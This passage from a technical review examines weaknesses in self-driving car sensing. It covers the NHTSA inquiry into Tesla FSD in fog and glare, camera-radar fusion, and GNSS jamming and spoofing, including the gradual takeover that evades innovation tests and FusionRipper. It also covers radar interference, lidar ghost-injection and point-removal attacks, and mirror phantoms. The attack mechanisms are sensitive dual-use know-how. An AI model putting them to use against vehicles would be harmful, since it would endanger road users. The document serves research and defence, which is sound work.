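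Vision-language models might also help a car detect when its camera images are degraded. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines how glare, fog, blur and partly blocked lenses affect calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model would become less confident as fog thickened. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest monitoring changes in the model's explanations. However, their test compared each corrupted image with the clean original, which a car in fog does not have. Each prediction also took 8 to 15 seconds on a data-centre processor, far too slow for driving.

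### The US inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving

A US investigation into Tesla centres on degradation detection. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while the driver supervises. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras to detect the road ahead. When it began removing radar, it added software meant to recognise when the cameras' view was too poor and to warn the driver.

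On October 17, 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation covering an estimated 2,410,002 cars. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla using FSD entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another injured someone.

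By the time the agency closed this first stage on March 18, 2026, it had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. The closing summary, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), finds that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, again with late or missing warnings, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

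Tesla began working on an update to the warning software on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 28, 2023. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That is a weak result for a remedy, since affecting a crash does not necessarily mean preventing it, and Tesla did not expect the update to make a difference in the other six.

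Tesla also said in April 2025 that a capability called "direct photon counting" eliminates the loss of performance caused by glare. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update to the warning software or which cars had it. The agency also believes it may have undercounted the crashes, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling kept the company from identifying them consistently.

The agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on the same day, a step required before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026). In the document opening that analysis, NHTSA expanded the inquiry to an estimated 3,203,754 cars, added six recent incidents, and said its concerns also applied to the updated warning software.

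On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asks how far away FSD can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and how long the system takes to recognise that its view is poor and alert the driver. It requests the training data and error counts of two versions of the warning software, and any trade-offs Tesla observed when it reduced false alarms. It also asks about a 2024 change in which Tesla turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

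In Request 4, the agency asks for all messages, reports and test records related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of using only cameras. The letter does not describe the document's contents, and the title alone is weak evidence of what Tesla's engineers concluded. The agency also asks whether 15 public statements are accurate, including Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

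The original deadline was August 12, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until September 23 to finish answering eight of the requests, including the one about the radar document. By early December, the agency had announced neither a recall nor an end to the investigation. According to Electrek, it typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would be by September 2027.

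Comparing FSD with human drivers in fog would require knowing how far each had driven in similar conditions, so nine crashes among millions of cars do not settle the question. The agency has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for mileage by weather. The crashes are better evidence about the warning software, because a warning just before impact is too late however rare such crashes are.

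### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Musk argues that sensors that disagree confuse the car, and that this ambiguity is a greater risk than relying on one kind of sensor, according to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated summary of public information. According to the same summary, Tesla developed its own high-precision radar and fitted it to some cars, but dropped it on the grounds that it lowered the system's signal-to-noise ratio. Tesla instead trains its camera software on data from its large fleet. In November 2026, it also changed how FSD controls speed in bad weather.

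Critics reply that radar keeps working in conditions that blind a camera. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* argues that radar would detect obstacles beyond visual range. Tesla's engineers advised against removing it, according to Electrek. Musk reportedly wrote in private messages that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but that no satisfactory radar was available, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which cites Electrek. If the report is right, part of the dispute is about how good radar has become since then.

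Both arguments have some mathematical support. Suppose the car estimates the sideways position of a vehicle ahead using a camera and a radar, whose errors have standard deviations of 0.5 metres and 1 metre respectively. A Kalman filter would give the camera 80% of the weight. Fog might then raise the camera's standard deviation to 3 metres, or stray reflections might raise the radar's to 5 metres.

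| Conditions | Camera alone | Radar alone | Combined, usual weights | Combined, correct weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both working normally | 0.50 m | 1.00 m | 0.45 m | 0.45 m |
| Camera in fog | 3.00 m | 1.00 m | 2.41 m | 0.95 m |
| Radar disturbed | 0.50 m | 5.00 m | 1.08 m | 0.50 m |

Musk's argument fits the last row, where adding the disturbed radar with the usual weights more than doubles the camera's error. But in fog, adding the radar helps even with the wrong weights, and it helps much more with the right ones. Who is right therefore depends largely on whether the software can identify which sensor is reliable.

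A similar trade-off applies to braking. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses fewer obstacles but brakes for the false alarms of both. Requiring both sensors to report the obstacle keeps false alarms low, but the car then misses anything that either sensor misses. Instead of following a fixed rule, software can give more weight to the radar in fog and to the camera in clear air, but this again requires it to recognise a degraded view.

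A second kind of sensor makes it easier for a car to recognise that fog has degraded its camera images. If the radar keeps detecting something 60 metres ahead where the camera shows empty road, one of them is wrong, and the car can slow down before determining which. A car with only cameras has to detect the problem from the degraded images themselves.

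## Satellite positioning under noise, jamming and spoofing

All three kinds of disturbance can affect a GNSS receiver. Reflections off buildings shift its computed position by metres, jamming stops it from computing a position, and spoofing gives it a false position that looks normal.

### How a receiver finds its position

Each satellite broadcasts its own position and the exact time of transmission. The receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get the distance. But the receiver's clock is much cheaper than the satellite's, and a clock error of one microsecond makes every distance wrong by 300 metres. The receiver therefore treats its clock error as another unknown. The measured distance to satellite $i$ is

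$$\rho_i = \lVert s_i - x \rVert + c\,b + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the satellite's position, $x$ is the car's position, $c$ is the speed of light, $b$ is the receiver's clock error, and $\varepsilon_i$ is all the remaining error. The car's position has three coordinates, so there are four unknowns and the receiver needs at least four satellites. Most receivers track more than four and use the extra ones as a check. If no combination of position and clock error fits all the distances closely, at least one distance is wrong.

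A GPS signal reaches the ground with a power of about $10^{-16}$ watts, dozens of times weaker than the background noise. The receiver can detect the signal only because it has a copy of the pattern each satellite repeats. It compares the incoming signal with that pattern over thousands of steps, and the noise mostly averages out.

Signal power falls with the square of the distance. A transmitter one kilometre from the car is 20,000 times closer than a satellite, so at equal power its signal arrives 400 million times stronger. Even a weak transmitter nearby can therefore drown out the satellite signals or imitate them.

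### Errors without an attacker

Charged particles in the upper atmosphere delay satellite signals, and the satellites' reported orbits and clocks are slightly wrong. Under an open sky, a basic receiver is typically off by a few metres, enough to place the car in the wrong lane. Tall buildings increase the error by blocking the satellites on both sides of the street, which leaves the receiver with little information about its sideways position.

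Correction services remove most of the shared error. A reference station at a known location calculates the errors in its measured distances and sends them to nearby cars, which receive signals that crossed almost the same atmosphere. Better receivers also track the radio wave itself, which has a wavelength of about 19 cm, and can reach centimetre accuracy. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) gives a listed error of 1 cm for the receiver used with Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software.

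These services cannot correct for reflections, because those depend on the buildings around each car. Suppose a building blocks the direct signal from a satellite 45 degrees above the horizon, and the receiver picks up a reflection from a wall 15 metres away on the other side of the street. The reflected path is $2 \times 15 \times \cos 45^\circ \approx 21$ metres longer than the direct one, so the receiver overestimates its distance to the satellite by that amount. The error persists while the car waits at a traffic light, so averaging doesn't remove it. The receiver can often identify one bad distance by comparing it with the others, but in a narrow street several may be wrong at once.

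### Jamming

Jamming adds noise until the receiver can no longer find the satellites' patterns. When fewer than four satellites remain, the receiver reports that it has no fix, so the car can rely on its other sensors, as it would in a tunnel. Weaker jamming is harder to handle because the receiver may keep reporting positions that are less accurate than usual.

Researchers can study jamming legally at Jammertest, a field test in the Norwegian village of Bleik. *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (2025) describes a 2024 test there in which jamming from a mountaintop made the positions from a receiver on a car roof much less accurate. In the high-power test, the jamming was over 250 times stronger than the satellite signals at distances of up to 73 km, according to *Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services* (2025). Buildings would shorten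 that range in a city.

### Spoofing and gradual takeover

Most civil satellite signals carry no proof of who sent them. A spoofer transmits forged signals whose distances all fit the same false position, so the receiver's consistency check passes and the false position appears valid. At Jammertest, the receiver on the car roof reported a false time and place during one spoofing test, then returned to normal soon after the transmission ended. *Guardian Positioning System* reports that some positions stayed correct despite the spoofing, partly because obstacles blocked the forged signals and the transmission was intermittent.

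The innovation test rejects a sudden jump of hundreds of metres, but a gradual takeover avoids the jump. At first, the forged signals match the car's true position, so the reported position doesn't change when the receiver starts following them instead of the weaker real ones. The attacker then moves the false position away slowly. To do this, the attacker must know accurately where the car is and, according to *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026), often its route and destination too.

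The Kalman filter from the gap example shows why the innovation test can miss this. Suppose a filter with the same settings tracks the car's sideways position using GNSS alone, and the false position moves by 5 cm per reading. The average innovation settles at 0.05/0.181 = 0.28 metres, about half its normal standard deviation, so the test rejects only about three readings in a thousand, up from one. After ten seconds, the estimate is wrong by nearly 5 metres.

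*GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026) describes how researchers spoofed a phone that was giving directions to a driver, and Shen and colleagues cite a spoofing demonstration on Tesla cars. *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications* (2026) shows that spoofing can also corrupt the data in the radio units that cars and roadside equipment use to exchange messages.

### Incidents on the road in 2025 and 2026

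Interference with aircraft and ships is much better documented than interference with cars. The International Civil Aviation Organization recorded 36,253 events from January 2023 to September 2024, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*. The European Space Agency's *No signal left behind* (2026) cites a count of more than 10,000 ships affected in the second quarter of 2025, an eightfold increase from the first quarter. Ships and airliners, unlike most cars, broadcast their positions openly, so outsiders can spot impossible tracks.

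On the evening of December 17, 2025, navigation failed in parts of the Chinese city of Nanjing. 陈 and 孟 (2026), writing in the science journal 科技导报, attribute the failure to temporary local suppression of civil GNSS signals, though many people blamed their maps or the phone network.

Polish media reported in 2025 that car-sharing apps showed cars from the Gdańsk area in the middle of Puck Bay, according to gov.pl's *When GPS lies*. The same page warns that rental scooters can slow down or brake abruptly when a wrong position places them in a restricted zone. A self-driving car might also respond to a false position without any input from its rider. Spider's Web's *Nowa fala ataków na sygnał GPS w Polsce. Nie ufajcie nawigacji* (2026) reported a new wave of interference in Poland in July 2026.

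In the United States, thieves have stolen more than $100 million of data-centre freight since June 2026, and in one of the largest thefts they spoofed the cargo's tracking coordinates. RNTF, an advocacy group for more resilient navigation, relays this NBC News report by way of Ars Technica in *Highway thieves are spoofing GPS to steal millions in data center-bound cargo* (2026). The account does not specify whether the thieves forged satellite signals or changed the tracking data by other means. Either way, they deceived the people monitoring the cargo, not a system steering the truck.

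None of these accounts describes a self-driving car leaving its lane because of a false position. That is only weak evidence that it has not happened, because monitoring on land is patchy. RNTF notes that the United States has no wide-area system for detecting GPS interference, and says it knows of no national figures on the use of such interference in cargo theft.

### Why a detailed map reduces the dependence on GNSS

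Many robotaxis carry a detailed map of the kerbs, walls and poles in their service area. The software compares each lidar scan or camera image with the map and finds the position where the two match best, often to within centimetres. GNSS can supply a rough starting position and another estimate to check against, but the car can usually keep driving without it. Each successful match also corrects the drift of the inertial unit.

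A car without such a map can still use its cameras to follow lane markings, but it relies mainly on GNSS to determine which road it is on. During an outage, it estimates its position from its wheels and inertial sensors. At the 2.4% drift that Nemec and colleagues measured, that estimate would be off by 24 metres after a kilometre. Spoofing could make the car take the wrong exit or apply the speed limit of a parallel road, even if its cameras kept it in its lane.

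Map matching is less accurate in rain or fog, when the map is out of date, and where the surroundings look alike for long stretches. Cars therefore often combine it with GNSS and inertial data, but a false GNSS position can then distort the combined position estimate.

### The 2020 attack on combined localisation

Shen and colleagues tested the localisation software in Baidu's Apollo, which combines GNSS, lidar map matching and inertial data in a Kalman filter. Its normal error is about 5 cm. GNSS supplies one position a second and lidar supplies five, so lidar usually corrects a small false shift in the GNSS position before the next GNSS position arrives.

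The researchers first searched for the most damaging series of false positions in each ten-second stretch of a recorded drive. In 76% of the stretches, even the worst series could not shift the estimated position by 0.9 metres, the distance they calculated would take a car off a local road. On a simulated drive with no sensor noise, the largest shift was under 8 cm. But in 14% of the stretches of the real drive, the estimate moved by more than 2 metres, and the error grew exponentially.

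The difference was mostly in how uncertain the filter was. Suppose the GNSS position has a standard deviation of 10 cm and the filter's own prediction has one of 5 cm. The filter gives the GNSS reading a weight of

$$K = \frac{0.05^2}{0.05^2 + 0.10^2} = 0.2.$$

If lidar matching has been poor for a while, the standard deviation of the prediction might rise to 20 cm. The weight then becomes 0.8, and a false reading moves the estimate four times as far. If the estimate moves far enough, the innovation test rejects the correct lidar position as implausible, and the filter then follows GNSS alone. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

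It also makes the car steer the wrong way. If the software wrongly calculates that the car has drifted right, it steers left, and the car leaves the centre of its lane.

The FusionRipper attack waits for one of these uncertain periods. When the attack could continue for two minutes, it shifted the position estimate far enough to take the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts on each of six recorded drives, and into the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%. These rates use the attack settings that worked best on each drive. With settings chosen from other drives, the averages were 84.2% and 80.7%. False positions with random errors of up to 10 metres succeeded in only 3.7% and 0.2% of attempts on one drive, so noise of that size would be much less dangerous than a planned attack.

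Shen and colleagues assume that the attacker follows the car, knows its position to within about 6 cm, and can control the receiver's output without making the signal look worse than usual. They added false positions to recorded data and, in a simulator, made a car running the full Apollo software hit a barrier and a stop sign. They did not transmit forged signals or attack a real car. They had no lidar map for five of the six drives, so they assumed perfect lidar positions, which made the attack harder.

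The researchers could obtain only one production-grade system of this kind, Apollo's, so they did not know whether Waymo or other companies were vulnerable. They contacted 29 companies before publication. According to their account in Synced (2021), 17 of these had started to investigate and one was working on a fix.

### What later work found

*The Ghost Navigator* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) showed that the effect of spoofing also depends on the car's motion. The 2020 study had found no strong link between inertial readings and the take-over effect. Zhang and colleagues found that their simulated filter gave GNSS more weight as acceleration increased, and that the same false positions caused larger errors at higher speeds. They then compared FusionRipper with an attack timed to the car's motion, adding errors to the forged positions to make the test more realistic.

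| Attack and test | Off the road | Into the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|
| FusionRipper, lowest rate on six drives | 97% | 91.3% |
| FusionRipper, settings from other drives | 84.2% | 80.7% |
| FusionRipper, retested by Zhang and colleagues | 59.5% | 45.5% |
| Motion-based attack by Zhang and colleagues | 82% | 73.5% |

FusionRipper did much worse in the retest, so the 2020 rates depend heavily on the test conditions, but the weakness remained. *Anomaly detection and secure position estimation against GPS spoofing* (2025) also describes an attack that passes the innovation test and sends a car off the road.

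Zhang and colleagues then tested a small research vehicle running Apollo, on a closed road at up to 4 metres per second. For legal reasons, they inserted false positions into the software rather than broadcasting them. The vehicle hit the kerb. The test shows that a false position can make a real vehicle steer off course, but not that an attacker could take over the receiver of a moving robotaxi by radio.

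### Defences

**Signal authentication** lets the receiver check that a message came from a real satellite. The satellite adds a code computed with a secret key and publishes the key later. The receiver then uses the key to verify the code, which a forger could not have computed before the key was published. Europe's Galileo system has offered authentication on its open signal since July 2025. Authentication does not stop an attacker from recording real signals and rebroadcasting them with a delay, because the codes in them are valid.

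**Several antennas** let the receiver measure where each signal comes from. Real satellites are spread across the sky, while forged signals from a single transmitter all arrive from the same direction. The receiver can also reduce its sensitivity in the direction of a jammer. The equipment must compare signals very precisely, and *Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection* notes that self-driving cars do not always carry it. An attacker with several transmitters would also be harder to detect.

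**Inertial cross-checks** compare the change in GNSS position with the movement measured by the car's sensors. They work well against sudden jumps but poorly against slow shifts. An uncorrected acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared adds up to 4.5 metres in 30 seconds, so a false shift of 2 metres in that time could be mistaken for ordinary drift.

Cameras can help here because lane markings show the car's sideways position directly. Shen, Luo and colleagues, in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, used them in 2023 to answer the FusionRipper attack. Their software calculates the car's distance from the lane centre twice, once from the camera and once from the combined position and the map. It then adds up the differences $r_i$ over time:

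$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + |r_i| - b).$$

The allowance $b$ covers ordinary disagreement. With an allowance of 0.3 metres, differences of 0.1 metres would leave the total at zero, but differences of 0.5 metres would add 0.2 metres each time until the total set off an alarm. This makes the method sensitive to small errors that persist.

The method detected all 562 attacks in the test before the car touched a lane line, with no false alarms. The attacks used only four recorded drives, so the false-alarm rate for a whole fleet could be higher. The method also needs visible lane markings, although only 0.8% of the successful attacks in the 2020 data happened where there were none.

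After an alarm, the car brakes to a stop in its lane. While it slows, the software gives less weight to whichever source shows the larger deviation from the lane centre, so an attacker cannot easily succeed by spoofing the camera instead. In a test on a full-sized research vehicle, the car stopped safely in its lane. Without the defence, it crossed the lane line and the researchers had to stop it. Stopping in a motorway lane is still dangerous, but a car without a reliable position may not be able to reach the hard shoulder safely.

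## False echoes in lidar, radar and ultrasonic sensors

Lidar, radar and ultrasonic sensors send out a signal and calculate distance from the time its echo takes to return. If a similar signal from another device, such as another car's radar or an attacker's pulsed laser, arrives while the sensor is listening, the sensor may report an object at a distance that depends only on when the signal arrived.

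The other signal is often much stronger than a real echo, because it travels only one way. For two identical radars facing each other at distance $d$, the ratio of the direct signal to the echo from the other car is

$$\frac{P_{\text{direct}}}{P_{\text{echo}}} = \frac{4\pi d^2}{A},$$

where $A$ is the car's effective reflecting area. For an area of 10 square metres and a distance of 100 metres, the direct signal is about 12,600 times stronger.

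Unlike a GNSS receiver, these sensors transmit their own signals, so they can check whether a received signal matches what they sent. Many remedies for false echoes make a sensor's signal easier to distinguish from others or harder to predict.

### Radars in dense traffic

Most car radars transmit chirps, short signals whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the radar is transmitting at a higher frequency, and the difference gives the distance. If the frequency rises by 10 MHz per microsecond, the echo from a car 75 metres ahead returns after 0.5 microseconds and is 5 MHz below the frequency the radar is then transmitting.

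Suppose a chirp from another radar arrives a time $\tau$ after the car's own chirp begins, and both start at the same frequency. If their frequencies rise at rates $\alpha_{\text{own}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{other}}$, the difference at time $t$ is

$$\Delta f = \alpha_{\text{other}}\,\tau + (\alpha_{\text{own}} - \alpha_{\text{other}})\,t.$$

When the rates are equal, the second term disappears and the difference stays constant, as it would for an echo. The radar then reports a ghost object, 75 metres away if $\tau$ is 0.5 microseconds. If the rates are 10 and 11 MHz per microsecond, the difference changes by 15 MHz during a 15-microsecond chirp, which spreads the interference over 225 metres of apparent distance. This raises the noise floor, the background level that an echo must exceed, instead of creating a distinct ghost.

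A ghost can cause unnecessary braking, while a higher noise floor makes the car detect real objects later. Radar echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance, so ten times as much noise divides the detection range by $10^{1/4}$, or about 1.8. A radar that could detect a car at 150 metres would then detect it at only 84 metres.

In *Automotive Radar Performance in Environments with Multiple Interference Sources* (2026), Longman, Mardiks and colleagues at General Motors simulated radar interference on a six-lane highway with 49, 143 or 334 vehicles and up to seven radars per vehicle. With 49 vehicles, the radar under test detected its target more than 95% of the time. In denser traffic, the detection rate could fall below 20% when most vehicles had radar.

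The results were worse with 143 vehicles than with 334, because vehicles in the densest traffic blocked more of the interference. Only 23 of the 334 had a clear line of sight to the test car, compared with 33 of the 143. *Analysis of Proactive Uncoordinated Techniques to Mitigate Interference in FMCW Automotive Radars* (2026) also finds that denser traffic reduces direct interference to front radars but increases it for corner radars, which have few vehicles between them and the cars in nearby lanes.

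Longman and colleagues also exposed real radars to up to 30 others, both outdoors and in a chamber that absorbs reflections. The measurements matched the simulation to within about 1.5 decibels, or 40% in power. This supports their model of the signals, but the forecast for real roads also depends on how many radars future cars carry and how those radars transmit. The researchers consider interference manageable today because relatively few vehicles have radar, but that number is growing as the United States, the European Union and Japan require automatic emergency braking.

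They compared four remedies:

- Giving radars in different positions on the car separate frequency bands helped, but less so in dense traffic with many radars.
- Using differently polarised signals, whose waves vibrate in different directions, can weaken interference about 30-fold. But reflections change the polarisation, and this method helped less than separate bands.
- Adding random delays between chirps made almost no difference, because the simulated radars already had varied signals.
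- Assigning each radar its own combination of time and frequency worked best and kept detection high even when most vehicles had radar.

The last method requires manufacturers to cooperate and radars to share a common clock, which GNSS could provide. If the radars relied on GNSS for this, a jammer might degrade them as well as the car's position estimate.

Miccoli, Todisco and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance and Collision Detection Strategies to Counteract Large-Scale FMCW Automotive Radar*, tested methods that need no cooperation. They assume that most current radars keep the same frequency, so two cars with overlapping frequencies can disturb each other for as long as they drive close together. In their simulation, a radar detected interference either by listening during pauses in its own transmissions or by counting its corrupted chirps, and then switched to a new random frequency.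 Listening worked better when a wide range of frequencies was available, and counting when the range was narrow.

Miccoli and colleagues simulated a highway with 150 vehicles per kilometre, each with one front radar and four corner radars. They counted a failure whenever a radar lost three bursts of chirps in a row. For the front radar, that takes 77 milliseconds, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 2.3 metres. One such gap is rarely dangerous, but frequent gaps would delay detection. The simulation used future radars operating around 140 GHz, though the researchers expect similar trends at today's frequencies.

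### Lidars that detect each other's pulses

Lidars interfere with each other less easily than radars do, because a lidar has a narrow beam and detects light for only a microsecond or two after each pulse. Light from another lidar can cause a false echo only if it arrives within that time and from the direction in which the first lidar is pointed. It can arrive directly or after reflecting off a nearby surface.

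*ShanghaiTech Mapping Robot is All You Need* (2024) describes a test of several lidars on one robot. Most of the lidars measured distance as precisely when running together as when running alone. Three produced false points behind a wall or below the floor, but they still returned enough good points to detect every real object, and filtering could probably remove the false ones.

False points can mislead detection software. *SSCATeR* (2025) describes lidar software for detecting drones. Interference from other lidars accounted for 20 of one detector's 106 false detections and 33 of another's 332. Reflected light from the other lidars caused more of these false detections than direct light, even though direct light produced more false points. The researchers suggest that the reflected points were about as bright as those from a real drone, while the direct points were much brighter than the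 drone points in the detectors' training data.

Neither test measured interference in road traffic, so these rates do not apply to robotaxis. The risk should still rise as more cars carry lidar and emit stray pulses. To prevent accidental interference, manufacturers vary the timing of pulses or give them a recognisable code, which also makes some attacks harder.

### Deliberate ghosts and hidden objects

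A lidar spoofer fires laser pulses at a car's lidar to make it record false distances. An attacker can use these pulses to add a ghost object to the lidar's picture or remove a real one. The car could then brake unnecessarily for the ghost or collide with the object it failed to detect.

To inject a ghost with a chosen shape, the attacker must know to within nanoseconds when the lidar will fire, and in which direction. A simpler method is to record the lidar's pulses and send them back after a delay. This can work even when the pulses carry a code, because the copies carry it too. However, the false points always appear farther away than the attacker.

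Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, studied nine lidars. Earlier experiments had mostly used the Velodyne VLP-16, a 2016 model with a predictable scan. On this model, the researchers injected more than 6,000 false points and could form the shape of a car or a person. Points within one scan were off by about 10 centimetres, and the whole shape shifted by about 35 centimetres between scans. A nearby car normally returns about 2,000 points, so the researchers could imitate one without exploiting any weakness in the detection software.

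Among the lidar models tested, forged pulses could form a chosen shape only on the VLP-16. The VLP-32c, another older model, fires two pulses at once, so one forged pulse creates two points at the same distance. The newer models randomise their timing or code their pulses.

**Timing randomisation** unpredictably varies the interval before each pulse. The attacker does not know when the next measurement will begin, so the false points appear at the wrong distances. Among the lidars tested, the standard deviation of the distance error ranged from 1.5 to 110 metres. False points meant to form the back of a car scattered along the laser beams instead.

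**Pulse coding** helps a sensor recognise the echoes from each of its own measurements. In *An Adaptive High Frequency Removal Attack to Bypass Pulse Fingerprinting*, Hayakawa, Sato and colleagues describe the common version, in which the lidar fires two pulses separated by a random interval and accepts a return only if its two pulses are separated by nearly the same interval. The lidar still occasionally accepts a false pair that matches by chance.

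An attacker can remove real points from a lidar's output by flooding the sensor with strong pulses, which it records instead of the weaker real echoes. Noise at random distances replaces the real points, and the attacker does not need to place false points accurately. Randomising the timing of the lidar's measurements does not prevent this, because a false pulse arrives during every measurement, no matter when the measurement begins.

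| Lidar | Protection | False points injected | Real points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | 5,358 |
| VLP-32c | Two pulses at once | 9,711 | 8,778 |
| Helios | Random timing | 3,203 | 4,108 |
| Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 | about 19,200 |
| L515 | Random timing | 321 | about 206,000 |
| OS1-32 | Random timing | 28 | 28 |
| XT32 | Coded pulses | 113 | 113 |

The numbers for the OS1-32 are low because the researchers had no laser suited to its unusual wavelength, so the results are not evidence that the sensor's timing protected it. In an outdoor test, the removal attack hid five real cars for over ten seconds from a detector used in Baidu's Apollo software.

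The researchers simulated a car driving at 40 km/h towards a stationary one, using the full Apollo software. With the Helios, the car crashed in all ten trials when the attack began 17 metres or more from the obstacle. It crashed in six of ten when the attack began at 15 metres and in none at 10 metres, probably because the car was already braking. With the XT32, it did not crash at any distance. Removal had sometimes made a detector miss an object even with coded pulses, but too rarely to hide the obstacle long enough for a crash.

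The detection software also affects which attack works. In simulated injection attacks on five detectors, a car-shaped ghost succeeded 80% to 100% of the time without timing randomisation and 16% to 34% on average with it. For one of these detectors, the attack's average success rate with randomised timing ranged from 10% to 100% depending on the training data. The most vulnerable version could recognise a car from as few as ten points, which also helped it find a real car after an attack had removed most of the car's points. A detector that is less sensitive to sparse points is harder to fool with a ghost but more likely to miss a real car during a removal attack.

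### Tests on moving vehicles

In the early experiments, the lidar was stationary or moved slowly. In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attacked lidars on a human-driven car travelling at up to 60 km/h (*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*). They placed the spoofer beside a straight private road, 10 metres from a pedestrian at the roadside. The spoofer automatically aimed at the lidar from up to 110 metres away.

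Coded pulses had protected the XT32 lidar in the 2023 study. A later attack used more closely spaced pulses, so that some pair was likely to match the lidar's code. The attacker must know roughly when the lidar will scan the object to be hidden. In stationary tests, the attack removed at least 96% of the points in the target area for both the XT32 and the AT128, another lidar with coded pulses, compared with at most 20% for the earlier method.

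The moving tests used the Horizon, which has random timing, and the AT128. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian. The attacks were carried out at 60 km/h.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
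| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

The Horizon results are strong evidence that removal works on a moving car. The attack worked about as well at 60 km/h as at 10 km/h. The researchers give a braking distance of 20 metres at 60 km/h, and a reaction time of half a second would add 8 metres, so a car that first detects a pedestrian 20 metres away could not stop in time.

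The AT128 results are harder to interpret because, between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack. The attack had a clear effect at longer distances, where it could delay braking, but the raw success rates overstate its effect at close range. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop in success to their equipment missing lidar signals it needed to time the attack.

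They also tested injection against the VLP-32c at 60 km/h, using a false wall that did not require precise control of each point. At 20 to 30 metres, the lidar recorded an average of about 1,000 false points. The wall could trigger hard braking even if it appeared in only a few scans.

The final tests used a small self-driving vehicle with the VLP-32c and Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car, but under attack it failed to detect the car and hit it at up to 5 km/h. In another test, while driving at 15 km/h, it stopped for a false wall and stayed there until the attack ended.

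These tests are closer to a real attack than the software-only GNSS tests, because the researchers fired real pulses at a lidar that was controlling a vehicle. But the vehicle was slow, used an older lidar model, and detected obstacles with lidar alone. The roadside equipment was expensive and needed a flat, straight road and a lidar at a known height. The researchers could not test Waymo's lidars, which are not for sale, and robotaxi companies may have other defences.

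More complex codes would make a false match less likely, but eye-safety rules limit the total laser power. If a lidar divides the same power among $N$ pulses, its range falls to about $1/\sqrt{N}$ of the original. A lidar with a range of 200 metres using one pulse would reach 141 metres with two and 100 metres with four. Sato and colleagues recommend making the timing as random as possible because this does not reduce the range, though it protects mainly against ghosts.

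To detect a removal attack, the car can look for the unusual random points the attack leaves behind. The car still cannot tell what the noise is hiding, so it should slow down and rely more on its cameras and radar. A second lidar may help less than expected if it does not cover the same area or if the attacker uses a second spoofer.

### Mirrors that redirect the car's own pulses

An attacker can also create false lidar points with a mirror, without sending any signal. The mirror redirects the lidar's pulses, but the software calculates positions as if each pulse had travelled in a straight line. If a pulse hits a mirror 5 metres away and then an object 7 metres from the mirror, it returns by the same route and the lidar places a point 12 metres away, behind the mirror. Random timing and pulse codes do not prevent this, because the lidar itself emitted the returning pulse.

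Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, tested how mirrors create false objects in lidar data, using an Ouster lidar on a car running Autoware. A small mirror produced a few false points, which the software labelled as an unknown object. With larger mirrors, the software reported a car with 65% and then 74% confidence. When the car drove itself at 8 km/h, it stopped for the false object. In some tests, the object appeared only when the car was a few metres from the mirror, which caused an abrupt stop.

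Mirrors can also hide an object. The researchers placed a 50-centimetre traffic cone 4 metres in front of the stationary car, with a mirror between them. The mirror reflected the pulses towards the ground, so the software registered a clear road and detected neither the cone nor the mirror. This effect is harder to notice than laser flooding because the false points look like an ordinary road surface.

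In a simulation based on these measurements, a car travelling at about 25 km/h braked for a phantom and stopped in around one second, and the car behind hit it. This happened with all three mirror arrangements reported. On a road, a collision would depend on the following driver's distance and reaction time as well as on the phantom. The attacker would also have to place a mirror in a suitable position on the car's route and leave it there unnoticed.

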